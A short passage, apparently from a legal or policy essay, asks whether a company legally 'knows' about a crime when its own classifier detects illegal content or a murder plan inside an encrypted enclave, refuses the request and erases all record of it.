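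Courts have yet to apply these rules to encrypted inference. If a company's own classifier recognises an illegal image or a plan for murder inside an enclave, refuses the request and erases everything, the company's software has detected the crime but no employee has learned anything. Whether that counts as knowledge is an open question in all three jurisdictions.
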